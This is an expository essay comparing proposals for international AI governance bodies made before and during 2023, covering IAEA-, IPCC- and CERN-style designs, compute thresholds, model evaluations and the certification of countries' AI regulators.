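# What the 2023 proposals for international AI institutions added to earlier scholarship

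## The 2023 proposals and how to judge what was new

In 2023, scholars, AI companies and governments proposed many international institutions to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Three founders of OpenAI wanted an agency for superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field) modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Others wanted an expert panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), or a shared research project like the physics laboratory CERN. Similar plans had been proposed earlier. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies, going back to a 2013 paper by Wilson. Wilson proposed a treaty on emerging technologies, with a group of experts to decide when a line of research was concerning enough that states had to regulate or suspend it.

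The 2023 proposals differed from earlier ones more in vocabulary than in the precedents they borrowed from, which were much the same before and after 2023. France and Canada were already planning an AI panel on the IPCC model in 2018, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists works from 2020 to 2024 that draw on the IPCC, CERN and the international civil aviation body. In 2023 people wrote of "frontier AI" (roughly, the most capable general-purpose models), testing models before release, limits set by the amount of computation used in training, and government safety institutes. Most earlier proposals had none of these. Some of them may be a response to what large language models had turned out to be able to do, and some may be older thinking under new names.

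OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The later dates come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In spring 2023 OpenAI's founders published their proposal. In July the White House agreed with seven AI companies on voluntary safeguards. In August China's rules on generative AI took effect. In October the White House issued an executive order on AI, and President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. Soon after Xi's announcement, the G7 released a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. In November the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

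### Four technical terms

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term *foundation model* in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). It means any model trained on broad data that people can then adapt to many different tasks. Their examples include GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. A user adapts GPT-3 by typing an instruction in ordinary language, and the model does a passable job on many tasks for which nobody explicitly trained it. A model trained only on weather records, or one that can only generate music, is much narrower. GPT-3 is also a *large language model*, a foundation model trained mainly to predict text.

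A *training run* is the computation that produces a model from data. BERT, an earlier language model from Google, is a small-scale example. The training software hides one word in a sentence ("I like ___ sprouts") and has the model predict it. If the hidden word is "Brussels" and the model predicts "green", an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal nodes influence one another, to make "Brussels" a little more likely next time. The software then moves on to the next sentence. For today's leading models, this first stage, called pre-training, covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers then refine the model in shorter rounds, for instance by rewarding answers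 that human raters prefer. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so a developer cannot find out what a model can do by reading its code.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, all on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the smallest version, which had 125 million adjustable parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest, which had 175 billion parameters and took about 1,400 times as much compute. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would finish the small run in 2.6 days and the large one in about ten years. These figures are estimates based on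 the size of the model and the amount of data, and they leave out a part of the computation that is usually less than a tenth of the total. A developer plans both the model size and the amount of data in advance, so it can estimate a run's compute before the run starts.

A *model evaluation* is a systematic assessment of what a model can do, or of what its use might lead to. A simple example is MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The tester gives the model the questions and counts the correct answers. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now get more than 90% right. A dangerous-capability evaluation can work the same way, with questions that test, for example, whether the model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. If the questions were in the training data, the score is inflated, and even without that problem, scores often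 overstate how useful a system is in practice. Timing also matters for regulators, because compute is known in advance, whereas an evaluation needs a model to test, so its result arrives after the developer has spent much or all of the training budget.

### Four tests of novelty

**Was the word in use before?** This is easy to check but shows little on its own. When Bommasani and colleagues coined "foundation model", they wrote that such models were "not new" from a technological point of view, since deep neural networks and the training method behind them had existed for decades. They considered and rejected existing terms, including "pretrained model" and "general-purpose model". In their view, scale and the way the field worked had changed. After 2019, researchers in language processing stopped building a separate model for each task and started adapting a handful of shared ones. The new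 term therefore marked a real change even though the underlying technology was old. An old idea can also go by another name, so finding no mention of "frontier AI" in texts from 2018 would prove very little.

**Was there a definition that an official could apply?** An official has to decide whether a particular company's model falls under a rule. Maas (*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, 2023) takes six criteria for a good legal definition from the legal researcher Jonas Schuett: it covers neither too much nor too little, and it is precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Maas adds a suggestion from the literature that it should be possible to tell before a model is released, and ideally before it is developed, whether the definition will cover it.

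"Foundation model" is a difficult term to use in regulation because it is unclear how broad "broad data" must be. The appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests that data could count as broad if it bears on many economically or strategically useful tasks, but concludes that concepts this vague may not suit a regulatory definition. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times the compute of the largest GPT-3. This definition keeps the vague term but is easier to administer because it adds a number that officials can check.

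A definition can pass this test and still be bad. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially setting the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials could easily apply that threshold, but chips improved so quickly that the government had to change it six times within a decade. Maas uses the case as an example of a legal term drifting from its purpose.

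**Did the idea have a role in an international design?** Mentioning model testing in a paper about world governance is different from specifying who tests, at whose request, and what follows from a bad result. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) provides a pre-2023 baseline. It proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would start as a focal point for policy debates and take on more of a regulatory role later, if enough states supported it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes a table that matches functions to bodies. Two of the functions, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs (models, data and compute), go to a proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization, but for the aim of safe development and use, both are marked only "maybe". A proposal can therefore give an idea a role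 without specifying much about it, and this is common. Maas and Villalobos found that most proposals were vague about the attributes an institution would need to do its work.

**Was there evidence from real models?** GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, and could pick up a new task from a description in the prompt. According to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had trained it specifically to do this or expected that it would. This observation of an existing system gives some support to the claim that developers do not know in advance everything a larger model will be able to do. Early proposals for an agency to track projects aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, had no AGI to examine. The case for such an agency may have been good, but it had to rest on argument and analogy.

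For this test, evidence counts only if people had it when they made the proposal and it supports the idea in question. What researchers found in 2025 bears on whether an idea has held up, which is a separate matter. Ho and colleagues pointed out that existing AI systems could already reinvent dangerous chemicals. This is a reason to worry about misuse, and perhaps a reason for somebody to test models, but it does not show that an international body should do the testing.

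### New compared with what?

The answers to all four questions depend on which earlier texts one searches. A narrow comparison includes only earlier proposals for new international institutions. Maas and Villalobos cover roughly this ground, and they explicitly exclude national laws with effects abroad, the application of existing international law to AI, the adaptation of existing organisations, and treaties that set up no organisation. A wide comparison adds these topics and all other earlier writing on governing AI, including advice to national regulators, company policies and technical papers on how to inspect a system.

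If an idea is missing from the narrow set, the people who designed international bodies had not taken it up. They may never have come across it, or they may have had a different kind of AI in mind. If it is missing from the wide set, nobody had published it at all. That claim is much stronger, and much harder to establish, because a careful reader can get through a few dozen institutional proposals but not everything else that was published. A single forgotten report from 2017 is enough to refute a claim that an idea first appeared in 2023, so claims of novelty based on the wide set are always provisional.

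Every earlier proposal for an international institution is also part of the earlier writing on AI governance, so only three results are possible. An idea can be new compared with both, new compared with neither, or new compared with the earlier proposals but not with the wider writing.

Here is an invented example of an idea that passes one comparison and fails the other. Suppose that in 2023 a group of scholars proposes "model escrow", which would require every developer of a large model to deposit a sealed copy with a United Nations office so that investigators can examine the exact version after an accident. They cite three accidents in which the company had overwritten the model before investigators could examine it. No earlier proposal for an international institution contains anything like it. But in 2019 a lawyer had published an article, also titled "model escrow", urging a national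 health regulator to hold copies of every diagnostic system sold to hospitals. She had no accidents to cite and argued from a hypothetical one.

| Question about model escrow | In earlier proposals for international institutions? | In any earlier AI governance writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Word in use | No | Yes, in 2019 |
| Definition an official could apply | No | Yes: diagnostic systems on sale to hospitals |
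| Role in an international design | No | No: the keeper was a national regulator |
| Evidence from real models | No | No: a hypothetical accident |

The idea was already in the 2019 article, so the middle column alone gives the scholars of 2023 too much credit. They did add an international keeper and three actual accidents, so their proposal was not merely recycled. Whether large language models had anything to do with it is still open, and depends on what was in the three accident reports. If the overwritten models were all hospital software of the kind the lawyer had worried about, the evidence was new in 2023 but had nothing to do with ChatGPT or similar models.

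## International proposals before 2023

*International AI Institutions*, a review by Maas and Villalobos, sorts 49 proposals by what the new international body would do: establish scientific consensus, build political agreement, coordinate national policies, enforce standards or bans, respond to emergencies, run joint research, or spread the benefits of AI. Proposals of all seven kinds existed before 2022. These early designs were weaker on practical matters, mainly how to identify the AI that a rule covered and how to detect violations by states or companies.

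Only some of these proposals were about AGI or superintelligence. Others covered all AI, including software already used in cars, banks and courts. These broader proposals could cite harms that were already happening, but they rarely included specific rules because "AI" is such a broad category. The proposals about AGI or superintelligence had a narrower subject, but they dealt with systems that nobody had built.

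### Proposals about AI in general

In *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, Chidambaram (2017) proposed a single international regulator for all applications of AI. In 2018, the legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, and they revised the proposal in 2020 in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They were mostly concerned with problems from systems in use or close to it: bias picked up from training data, loss of privacy, people losing skills to machines, autonomous weapons, and a race between countries that tempts developers to cut corners on safety. They argued that countries could not handle these problems separately, because one country's rules affect other countries in ways its own lawmakers have little ability or desire to control.

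Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organisation would have been a forum that also set standards, with members from governments, industry and universities. It would have sat in a neutral country and begun with soft law. Soft law usually means written commitments that are not legally binding, but Erdélyi and Goldsmith use a wider definition from Abbott and Snidal, under which a rule is soft if it is imprecise, obliges only weakly, or gives a third party little power to interpret and apply it. A binding treaty that told states to develop AI "responsibly", and left each state to decide what that meant, would therefore be soft law. The organisation could harden over time, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade did when it became the World Trade Organization.

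A body that starts without binding rules does not need inspectors or a definition of which systems are regulated. By 2020 Erdélyi and Goldsmith were no longer sure that the body had to be new, and thought an existing initiative might fill the role. They named several, including a new AI policy observatory at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), work at UNESCO, and a panel that France and Canada were setting up.

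The plan for an international AI panel dated from 2018 and followed the model of the IPCC, which assesses research and reports to governments without telling them what to do. Such a panel needs no power over laboratories or companies. According to Maas and Villalobos, many researchers supported the plan. Miailhe wanted a large global group of experts to prepare for governance. Kemp and others (2019) wanted the panel to measure and forecast progress in AI, with a full assessment every three years and quick reports on special issues in between. The quick reports would have mattered because a panel that published its first full assessment in 2019 would have published its second in 2022, two years after GPT-3.

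One objection to the panel is that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments. Roberts makes this point and adds that scientists agree much less about some AI risks than about climate change. This is a good reason to expect a weaker panel, but perhaps not a reason to have none, since somebody has to do the early assessments. By May 2020, the French and Canadian initiative had changed its name to the Global Partnership on AI.

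Kemp and others proposed two further bodies with no direct regulatory role. One would coordinate existing efforts to govern AI and promote treaties on neglected issues. The other, a UN AI Research Organization, would build AI for public purposes such as meeting international development targets, and might also do basic research under safe conditions.

In 2022 Jernite and others proposed an international structure for managing the language data used to train large language models, with an organisation that would draw up management plans and restrictions on access. At least one design from before 2023 was therefore a response to language models, but it covered the data that goes into them and not what the finished models might do.

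### Proposals about AGI and superintelligence

Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*, proposed a single treaty covering AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology, partly because he expected the three to overlap. His worry about AI was that a machine could improve its own design until it far exceeded human intelligence. He thought that only bioengineering posed a catastrophic risk at the time. His concern about bioengineering was supported by a real case, in which scientists in 2011 had engineered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread easily among ferrets, while his concern about AI rested on predictions.

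The treaty's experts would act when they found "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded an acceptable level. Wilson's examples include a swarm of tiny robots that search for oil underground. Once states had restricted such a technology based on the experts' finding, anyone who wanted to pursue it would have to rebut the concern.

Wilson recognized that for some technologies, no amount of research would let anyone estimate the probability of disaster. In those cases, the experts would decide what steps would prevent the worst outcome, and states would have to take them if the cost was modest. His example for AI is requiring an approved failsafe in any superintelligent system with direct or indirect control over weapons. Somebody would have to examine the system before approving its failsafe, which resembles the later practice of testing models before release, though Wilson does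 not describe the examination.

Wilson proposed that laboratories doing work above a certain threshold of danger register with an international authority, give notice of regulated activities and open their records to inspectors. Experts would set the threshold. He took the idea from a 2002 American law that requires food producers to register with the Food and Drug Administration. He also wanted to monitor particular machines. His example was DNA synthesisers fitted with electronic locators and designed not to produce dangerous sequences, and he offered no equivalent for AI.

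The experts, whom Wilson compared to the US Environmental Protection Agency, could have issued permits, banned technologies and set safety rules unless a majority or two-thirds of the member states voted to overrule them. They would have included lawyers, officials and members of civil society as well as scientists. In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (2013), an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Wilson and Baum considered the UN Environment Programme as a host for such a treaty, but AI seemed to fall outside its mandate, and they leaned towards creating a new body.

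Castel and Castel (2016), in *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, started from the law of the sea, which treats the deep seabed as the "common heritage of mankind". No state can claim it, and an international authority controls who may mine it. They wanted the same status for superintelligence. Companies and public bodies could work on it with a licence, under an international authority, for peaceful purposes only. They also wanted all UN members to do the research together, as countries had done with the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project. They remarked that a few institutes and well-known individuals were concerned about superintelligence, but no state or human rights organisation seemed much concerned.

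Castel and Castel doubt that inspectors could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, because practically any engineer with a personal computer could develop the software in secret. They also think that conventions restricting research on superintelligence would be hard to monitor. Their point about personal computers was largely wrong for the kind of AI that arrived a few years later. They mention the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, which cost $390 million and could perform 33.86 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, it would have needed about 107 days to train the largest GPT-3. An engineer could not have trained GPT-3 at home, but could still run or adapt a small model that had already been trained.

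In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) worried about a race to build the first AGI. They thought that states would want AGI for an advantage over rivals, that companies would want it for profit, and that both might neglect safety to get there first. They also thought that mutually assured destruction, which had helped keep an unstable peace between nuclear powers, would not be enough, because an AGI could give a state many more ways to harm another, such as wrecking its economy or its power grid. They therefore proposed that countries pool their resources in a special UN agency, which would build the world's first and only AGI.

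Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy also wanted a global watchdog to track AGI programmes, with legal authority to stop unlawful ones. It would struggle with rogue actors, their term for individuals or small groups without government or corporate backing. They conceded that such people may lack the resources to build AGI, but thought it unwise to rely on this. As evidence that AI was advancing quickly, they cited AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player well before some experts expected. That is a fair reason to distrust forecasts, but AlphaGo gives little indication of what an AGI programme would look like to a watchdog.

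Turchin and others (2019) described the most powerful institution, a UN-backed agency. It would need to control AI so tightly and quickly that it would amount to a world government for that one purpose.

The idea of an AGI monopoly also has a nuclear precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international Atomic Development Authority a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union would not accept it. In the mid-2010s, Dewey suggested a joint international project with a similar monopoly over hazardous AI development, but admitted that it might be politically impossible.

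Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the nuclear negotiations for lessons but did not design an AI body. They found that radical schemes for international control can win wide support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. The American report behind the Baruch Plan argued that an authority that only inspected would fall behind the science, and that it had to do advanced nuclear research itself to know what to look for. Of the AI proposals, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's comes closest to meeting this requirement, since the agency building the AGI would at least know how one is built.

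### The designs compared

Two more lawyers proposed agencies modelled on the IAEA. According to Maas and Villalobos, Nindler (2019) wanted an international enforcement agency for safe AI research and development. It would support a new treaty, write safety protocols and prevent the use of AI for military purposes, and in extreme cases the UN Security Council could authorise force. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, argued that states had to act together because harmful AI systems would not stay within one jurisdiction. His International Artificial Intelligence Agency would enforce a red line against the "weaponization" of AI, which in the narrow sense meant lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and in the broad sense also covered systems that posed a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable.

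| Proposal | What it would govern | What triggers a rule | How compliance is checked | Parties | Technical expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 2013 | Bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI that could cause a catastrophe | Experts find reasonable grounds for concern | Registration of laboratories, notice of planned work, inspection of records | States | A standing body of experts |
| Castel and Castel, 2016 | Superintelligence | Any work on it needs a licence | An international authority controls licence holders | All UN members; licensed companies and public bodies | Joint research |
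| Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2018 | AI in general | None at first | No checks at first | States, with industry and universities | The members |
| Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018 | AGI programmes | An unlawful attempt to build AGI | A watchdog tracks programmes and can halt them | States, through the UN | A UN agency that builds AGI |
| Nindler, 2019 | AI research and development; military uses | Breach of the agency's protocols | Inspection, on the IAEA precedent | States that join the treaty | The agency, which writes the protocols |
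| Kemp and others, 2019 | Nothing directly | None | No checks | States and the UN | An expert panel and a UN research body |
| Turchin and others, 2019 | AI that needs containing | – | Very tight central control | The UN | – |
| Chesterman, 2021 | Autonomous weapons; uncontrollable AI | Crossing the red line | Graduated enforcement; forensic work after incidents | States, with a governing board | The agency's own staff |
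| Baruch Plan, 1946 (studied by Zaidi and Dafoe) | Dangerous nuclear activities | Any such activity outside the authority | Inspection by the authority | UN members | The authority's own research |

The rows for Nindler, Kemp and Turchin follow Maas and Villalobos, who give no detail where there is a dash.

At least 17 of the 49 proposals in the review date from before 2023, counting each new body separately even where one paper suggests several. They include three versions of the panel (by France and Canada, by Miailhe, and by Kemp and others), two further bodies from Kemp and others, and two from Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy. Wilson, Castel and Castel, Erdélyi and Goldsmith, Nindler, Turchin, Chesterman, Dewey, and Jernite and others account for one each. The 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed the last two, a coalition to promote technology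 that fits democratic values and a programme to help other countries adopt it.

Seventeen is a minimum, because the count leaves out narrower designs such as regional agencies, research hubs, a training academy for AI law and agreements to build trust between militaries. Many of these also predate 2023, and including them would probably raise the pre-2023 share to about half. The review's list of 49 is also incomplete, since it omits Chidambaram's regulator.

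Of the 17 designs in the table, only five are specifically about AGI, superintelligence or a monopoly on hazardous AI: one each from Castel and Castel, Turchin, and Dewey, and two from Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy. Wilson and Chesterman cover superintelligent or uncontrollable systems among other things. The remaining ten are about AI in general, or about research and data. A focus on AGI therefore cannot explain why the early designs lacked the ideas of 2023. None of the 17, as their authors or Maas and Villalobos describe them, limits training compute, requires a general test before release or relies on a national testing institute. Other writers on AI governance were already discussing computing power, audits and government monitoring by then.

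### What an inspector would have looked for

A state declares to the IAEA how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. An inspector measures what is there and compares the result with the declaration. If material is missing, the state has to explain.

An inspector from Chesterman's proposed agency, visiting a military laboratory in 2021, could not have told just by looking at an armed drone whether it was an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control. The same drone might wait for a person to approve each target or choose its targets itself, and the difference could be one software setting. The inspector would have needed the software, the operating orders and the records of past missions, and the laboratory could have changed the setting after the visit.

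An inspector would also need a definition of meaningful human control. States discussed lethal autonomous weapons in 2014 and 2015 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Castel and Castel report that by the end of 2015 most delegations agreed that machines should not make life-and-death decisions and that the talks should continue. Those points of agreement would be of little use to an inspector.

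The broader red line is harder still to check, because saying that a system poses a real risk of being uncontrollable means predicting what it would do if people tried to stop it. Suppose the inspector next visits a company with a copy of GPT-3. Reading the model's parameters would not help her. She could type instructions and study the answers, but she would have to know which answers were a bad sign. GPT-3 was not, as far as anyone knows, uncontrollable, but she would have had no method for telling it apart from a system that was. Chesterman's agency would have drawn up safety standards, which might in time have supplied a method, but the proposal left this hardest part of the design to be worked out later.

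Other parts of Chesterman's proposed agency would have had an easier job, because their work starts after something has gone wrong. The agency would have collected and shared information about "rogue" AI, given early notice of emergencies and developed the forensic skills to identify who was responsible. After a power grid crashes, for example, investigators have to trace the system that caused the crash, rather than predict which systems are dangerous. But Chesterman warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful system to any particular jurisdiction.

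Nindler's inspectors would have had a different task, checking compliance with safety protocols written by his proposed agency. They could check whether a laboratory kept the required logs or restricted access to its computers without understanding the AI. But these checks would be useful only if the protocols required the right precautions, and somebody would still have to work out which precautions make a system safe. The ban on military purposes is less promising, because a program that finds vehicles in photographs can be used for both traffic planning and artillery. Nindler also cited the body that prepares for a worldwide ban on nuclear tests. Its monitoring stations can detect the shock of an explosion from other countries, but training a model produces no such shock.

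In defence of these proposals, the IAEA also lacked some of its methods when it began work in 1957. It adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gained stronger powers of verification only in 1997. Maas and Villalobos cite this history as a warning that such an agency might grow too slowly for AI, but it also shows that states can found an agency before they know exactly how it will inspect. However, physicists could already measure uranium in 1957, whereas in 2021 nobody had a comparable measure for whether an AI system was controllable. Stewart, one of the critics in the review, therefore thinks the IAEA's safeguards are the wrong thing to copy, since inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material. He prefers another IAEA service, in which outside experts assess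 whether a country's regulators are ready for a nuclear programme.

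## International proposals of 2023

In July 2023 Ho and colleagues, a group of eleven from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, listed eight things that international bodies could do about advanced AI and grouped them into four possible institutions. They did not recommend building all four or claim that their grouping was the best. For each institution, they explained how it could help and why it might fail.

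| Institution | Functions | Existing bodies it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | IPCC; the panel that studies ozone depletion |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards; help countries apply them; monitor compliance; control inputs such as chips, data and models | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); IAEA; the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering |
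| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop frontier AI; give more people access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |
| AI Safety Project | Do or support research on AI safety | CERN; the ITER fusion project |

### The authors' doubts about their own institutions

The commission revived the 2018 idea of an IPCC for AI, and Ho and colleagues cited Miailhe's version of it. They thought the aim worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that a commission could reach a consensus. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. There was much less research on the risks of advanced AI, so if governments nominated the experts, there would be no established discipline to protect them from political pressure. Broad representation would make the commission more legitimate but might also make agreement harder. Ho and colleagues therefore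 suggested that less formal panels, with less political authority, might keep up with AI better.

The governance organisation would write safety standards and help national regulators apply them. Ho and colleagues leave open how it would check compliance. The mildest method is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, which for AI might mean registering training runs. A stricter method is to audit governments, as the ICAO does for aviation. They also mention finding and inspecting large data centres, partly on the model of the IAEA, but only as an idea "some observers" have asked about. They add that countries may be harder to persuade if the monitoring is more intrusive.

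Their doubts about this organisation are mostly practical. Setting international standards is slow, while models that had been at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Billions of people use AI every day, so somebody would have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to regulate. In a more ambitious agreement, states might suspect each other of cheating, or worry that inspectors would pass their secrets to rivals. To attract members, the organisation could offer computing power or access to AI, and members could refuse to import AI from countries it had not certified.

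Monitoring is easier while advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power, because large data centres are hard to hide. This may not last. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost about $1 million in 2027. They thought states might eventually want to control chips and other inputs for this reason, although the same chips have many harmless uses.

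The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build AI for people whom companies serve badly, for instance because the products do not work well in their language. Access to AI may not be what these people lack most, since they may also need education, infrastructure and local businesses that can use it. Powerful models also have dangerous uses. The collaborative might want a model that can find and repair security flaws in a power grid, but an attacker could use the same model to find and exploit them.

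The AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to companies' models. Companies might refuse access, because a researcher who can study a model closely may be able to copy it. This is less of a problem for some research. Testers can often send a model questions over the internet without holding its weights, and researchers who study how models work internally need weights, but perhaps not those of the newest model. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how developers build the systems and may do more good.

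### Certifying countries instead of companies

In August 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues) detailed one version of the governance organisation. Its International AI Organization has almost the same name as the body Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed in 2018 but a very different function. It would certify countries that regulate AI properly, and other countries would restrict trade with those that failed certification.

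The scheme covers civilian AI, meaning all AI except what states build for sensitive purposes such as war or intelligence. Trager and colleagues thought that military AI needed rules too, but that arms control would take longer. They also pointed out that companies were ahead of governments, since in 2022 the US government invested about $3 billion in AI and American companies invested about $47 billion.

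The scheme would work like this:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards for frontier AI. They draw on technical advice from companies, which have most of the expertise.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with the companies. The regulator might license developers, test models or require outside audits.
3. The international organisation checks whether the state's regulation meets the standards and, if it does, certifies the state. A country with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies on its behalf.
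4. Participating states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.
5. After giving states some time to prepare, the organisation can make these trade restrictions a condition of certification.

The last step is meant to fix a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each state would rather let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. A state that kept trading freely with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate, and with it free access to the other members' markets. States could therefore safely stop enforcing the rules only if a group of them agreed to stop together.

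Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state oversees aviation and publishes the results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration decides that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. Shipping is similar. The International Maritime Organization has no enforcement powers, but ports can detain or turn away ships from states that break its rules.

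This design avoids part of the problem an inspector from Chesterman's agency would have faced, because no international official needs to look inside a leading company's model. The company's secrets stay with its national regulator, which may make the scheme easier for the United States or China to accept. But the national regulator still has to be able to recognize a dangerous model. For this, Trager and colleagues relied on model evaluations, which they called an emerging field, and their first recommendation was to develop consensus on evaluations and minimum standards.

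The import ban would be hard to apply. Suppose a carmaker in a certified country uses a model from an uncertified one to write part of its braking software. A customs officer could not tell this from the finished car. Trager and colleagues discuss a comparable problem with timber, where certified and uncertified wood look alike, so auditors follow the wood from the forest to the shop. They note that digital goods can be just as hard to tell apart, though preventive measures exist. An auditor would probably have to examine how the carmaker wrote its software, which is much more work than checking where an aeroplane comes from.

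The threat of losing trade also depends on who joins. Trager and colleagues cited 2022 data in which the United States produced 16 significant machine learning systems, the United Kingdom eight and China three. If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban products that used many of the best models, and might suffer more from the ban than American companies would. Trager and colleagues allowed for starting with a small group of states and expanding it later. Ho and colleagues warned that a club of like-minded countries can make decisions more easily but can find it harder to recruit others.

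### Letters, essays and OpenAI's agency

The other well-known proposals of 2023 were shorter and less detailed. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Outsiders could not easily convert this limit into an amount of compute, because OpenAI had not published how much it used to train GPT-4. The leading laboratories did not pause.

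In an April article in *The Economist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Anka Reuel called for an International Agency for AI. It would be neutral and non-profit, with support from governments, companies, academics and the wider public. Reuel later helped write the much more detailed proposal for certifying countries.

In May, OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency like the IAEA in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed their systems. Companies would begin following the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement it. The founders also suggested that, to keep development safe, governments might merge many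 of the leading projects into one, or everyone might agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year.

OpenAI's founders gave no figure for the threshold, but they did not want licences or audits for models well below it. They thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. OpenAI was selling such systems, so it had an interest in putting the threshold above them. The founders were worried about superintelligence, as Castel and Castel had been in 2016, and they relied on a forecast that AI might outperform experts in most fields within ten years. Unlike Castel and Castel, they suggested a way to find the projects an authority would regulate, which was to track computing power and energy use.

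In *Foreign Affairs* in August, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a scientific panel like the IPCC, an effort to prevent an arms race between the United States and China, and a body modelled on the Financial Stability Board to deal with crises. They argued that technology companies had so much control over AI that governments needed to bring them into the negotiations.

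Two proposals put more weight on limiting what developers could train. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wanted an international agency whose approval developers would need for large training runs. In October, shortly before the Bletchley summit, another open letter called for an AI treaty with a worldwide limit on training compute. The limit would fall over time because better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same compute. An international commission would monitor compliance, and a joint laboratory would work on AI safety.

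### How widespread the new ideas were

The table leaves out Marcus and Reuel and Bremmer and Suleyman, who wrote about governing AI more generally.

| Proposal | Frontier category | Testing before release | Compute threshold | Government technical bodies | Companies as parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Outside audits of safety protocols | No; a named model sets the limit | New regulators | The letter addresses laboratories directly |
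| OpenAI, May | Superintelligence projects | The authority tests systems and can restrict deployment | Possible, with no figure | Countries could apply the scheme first | Companies start voluntarily |
| Ho and colleagues, July | Yes, loosely defined | One possible safety protocol | No | A planned British task force, as an example | Possible participants |
| Trager and colleagues, August | Yes, based on risk to public safety | Evaluations at all stages | A cap, as an option | National regulators | States join; companies give advice |
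| PauseAI | Large training runs | The agency approves deployment | Approval above a certain size | An international agency | No |
| Treaty letter, October | No | No | Yes, falling over time | A commission and a joint laboratory | No |

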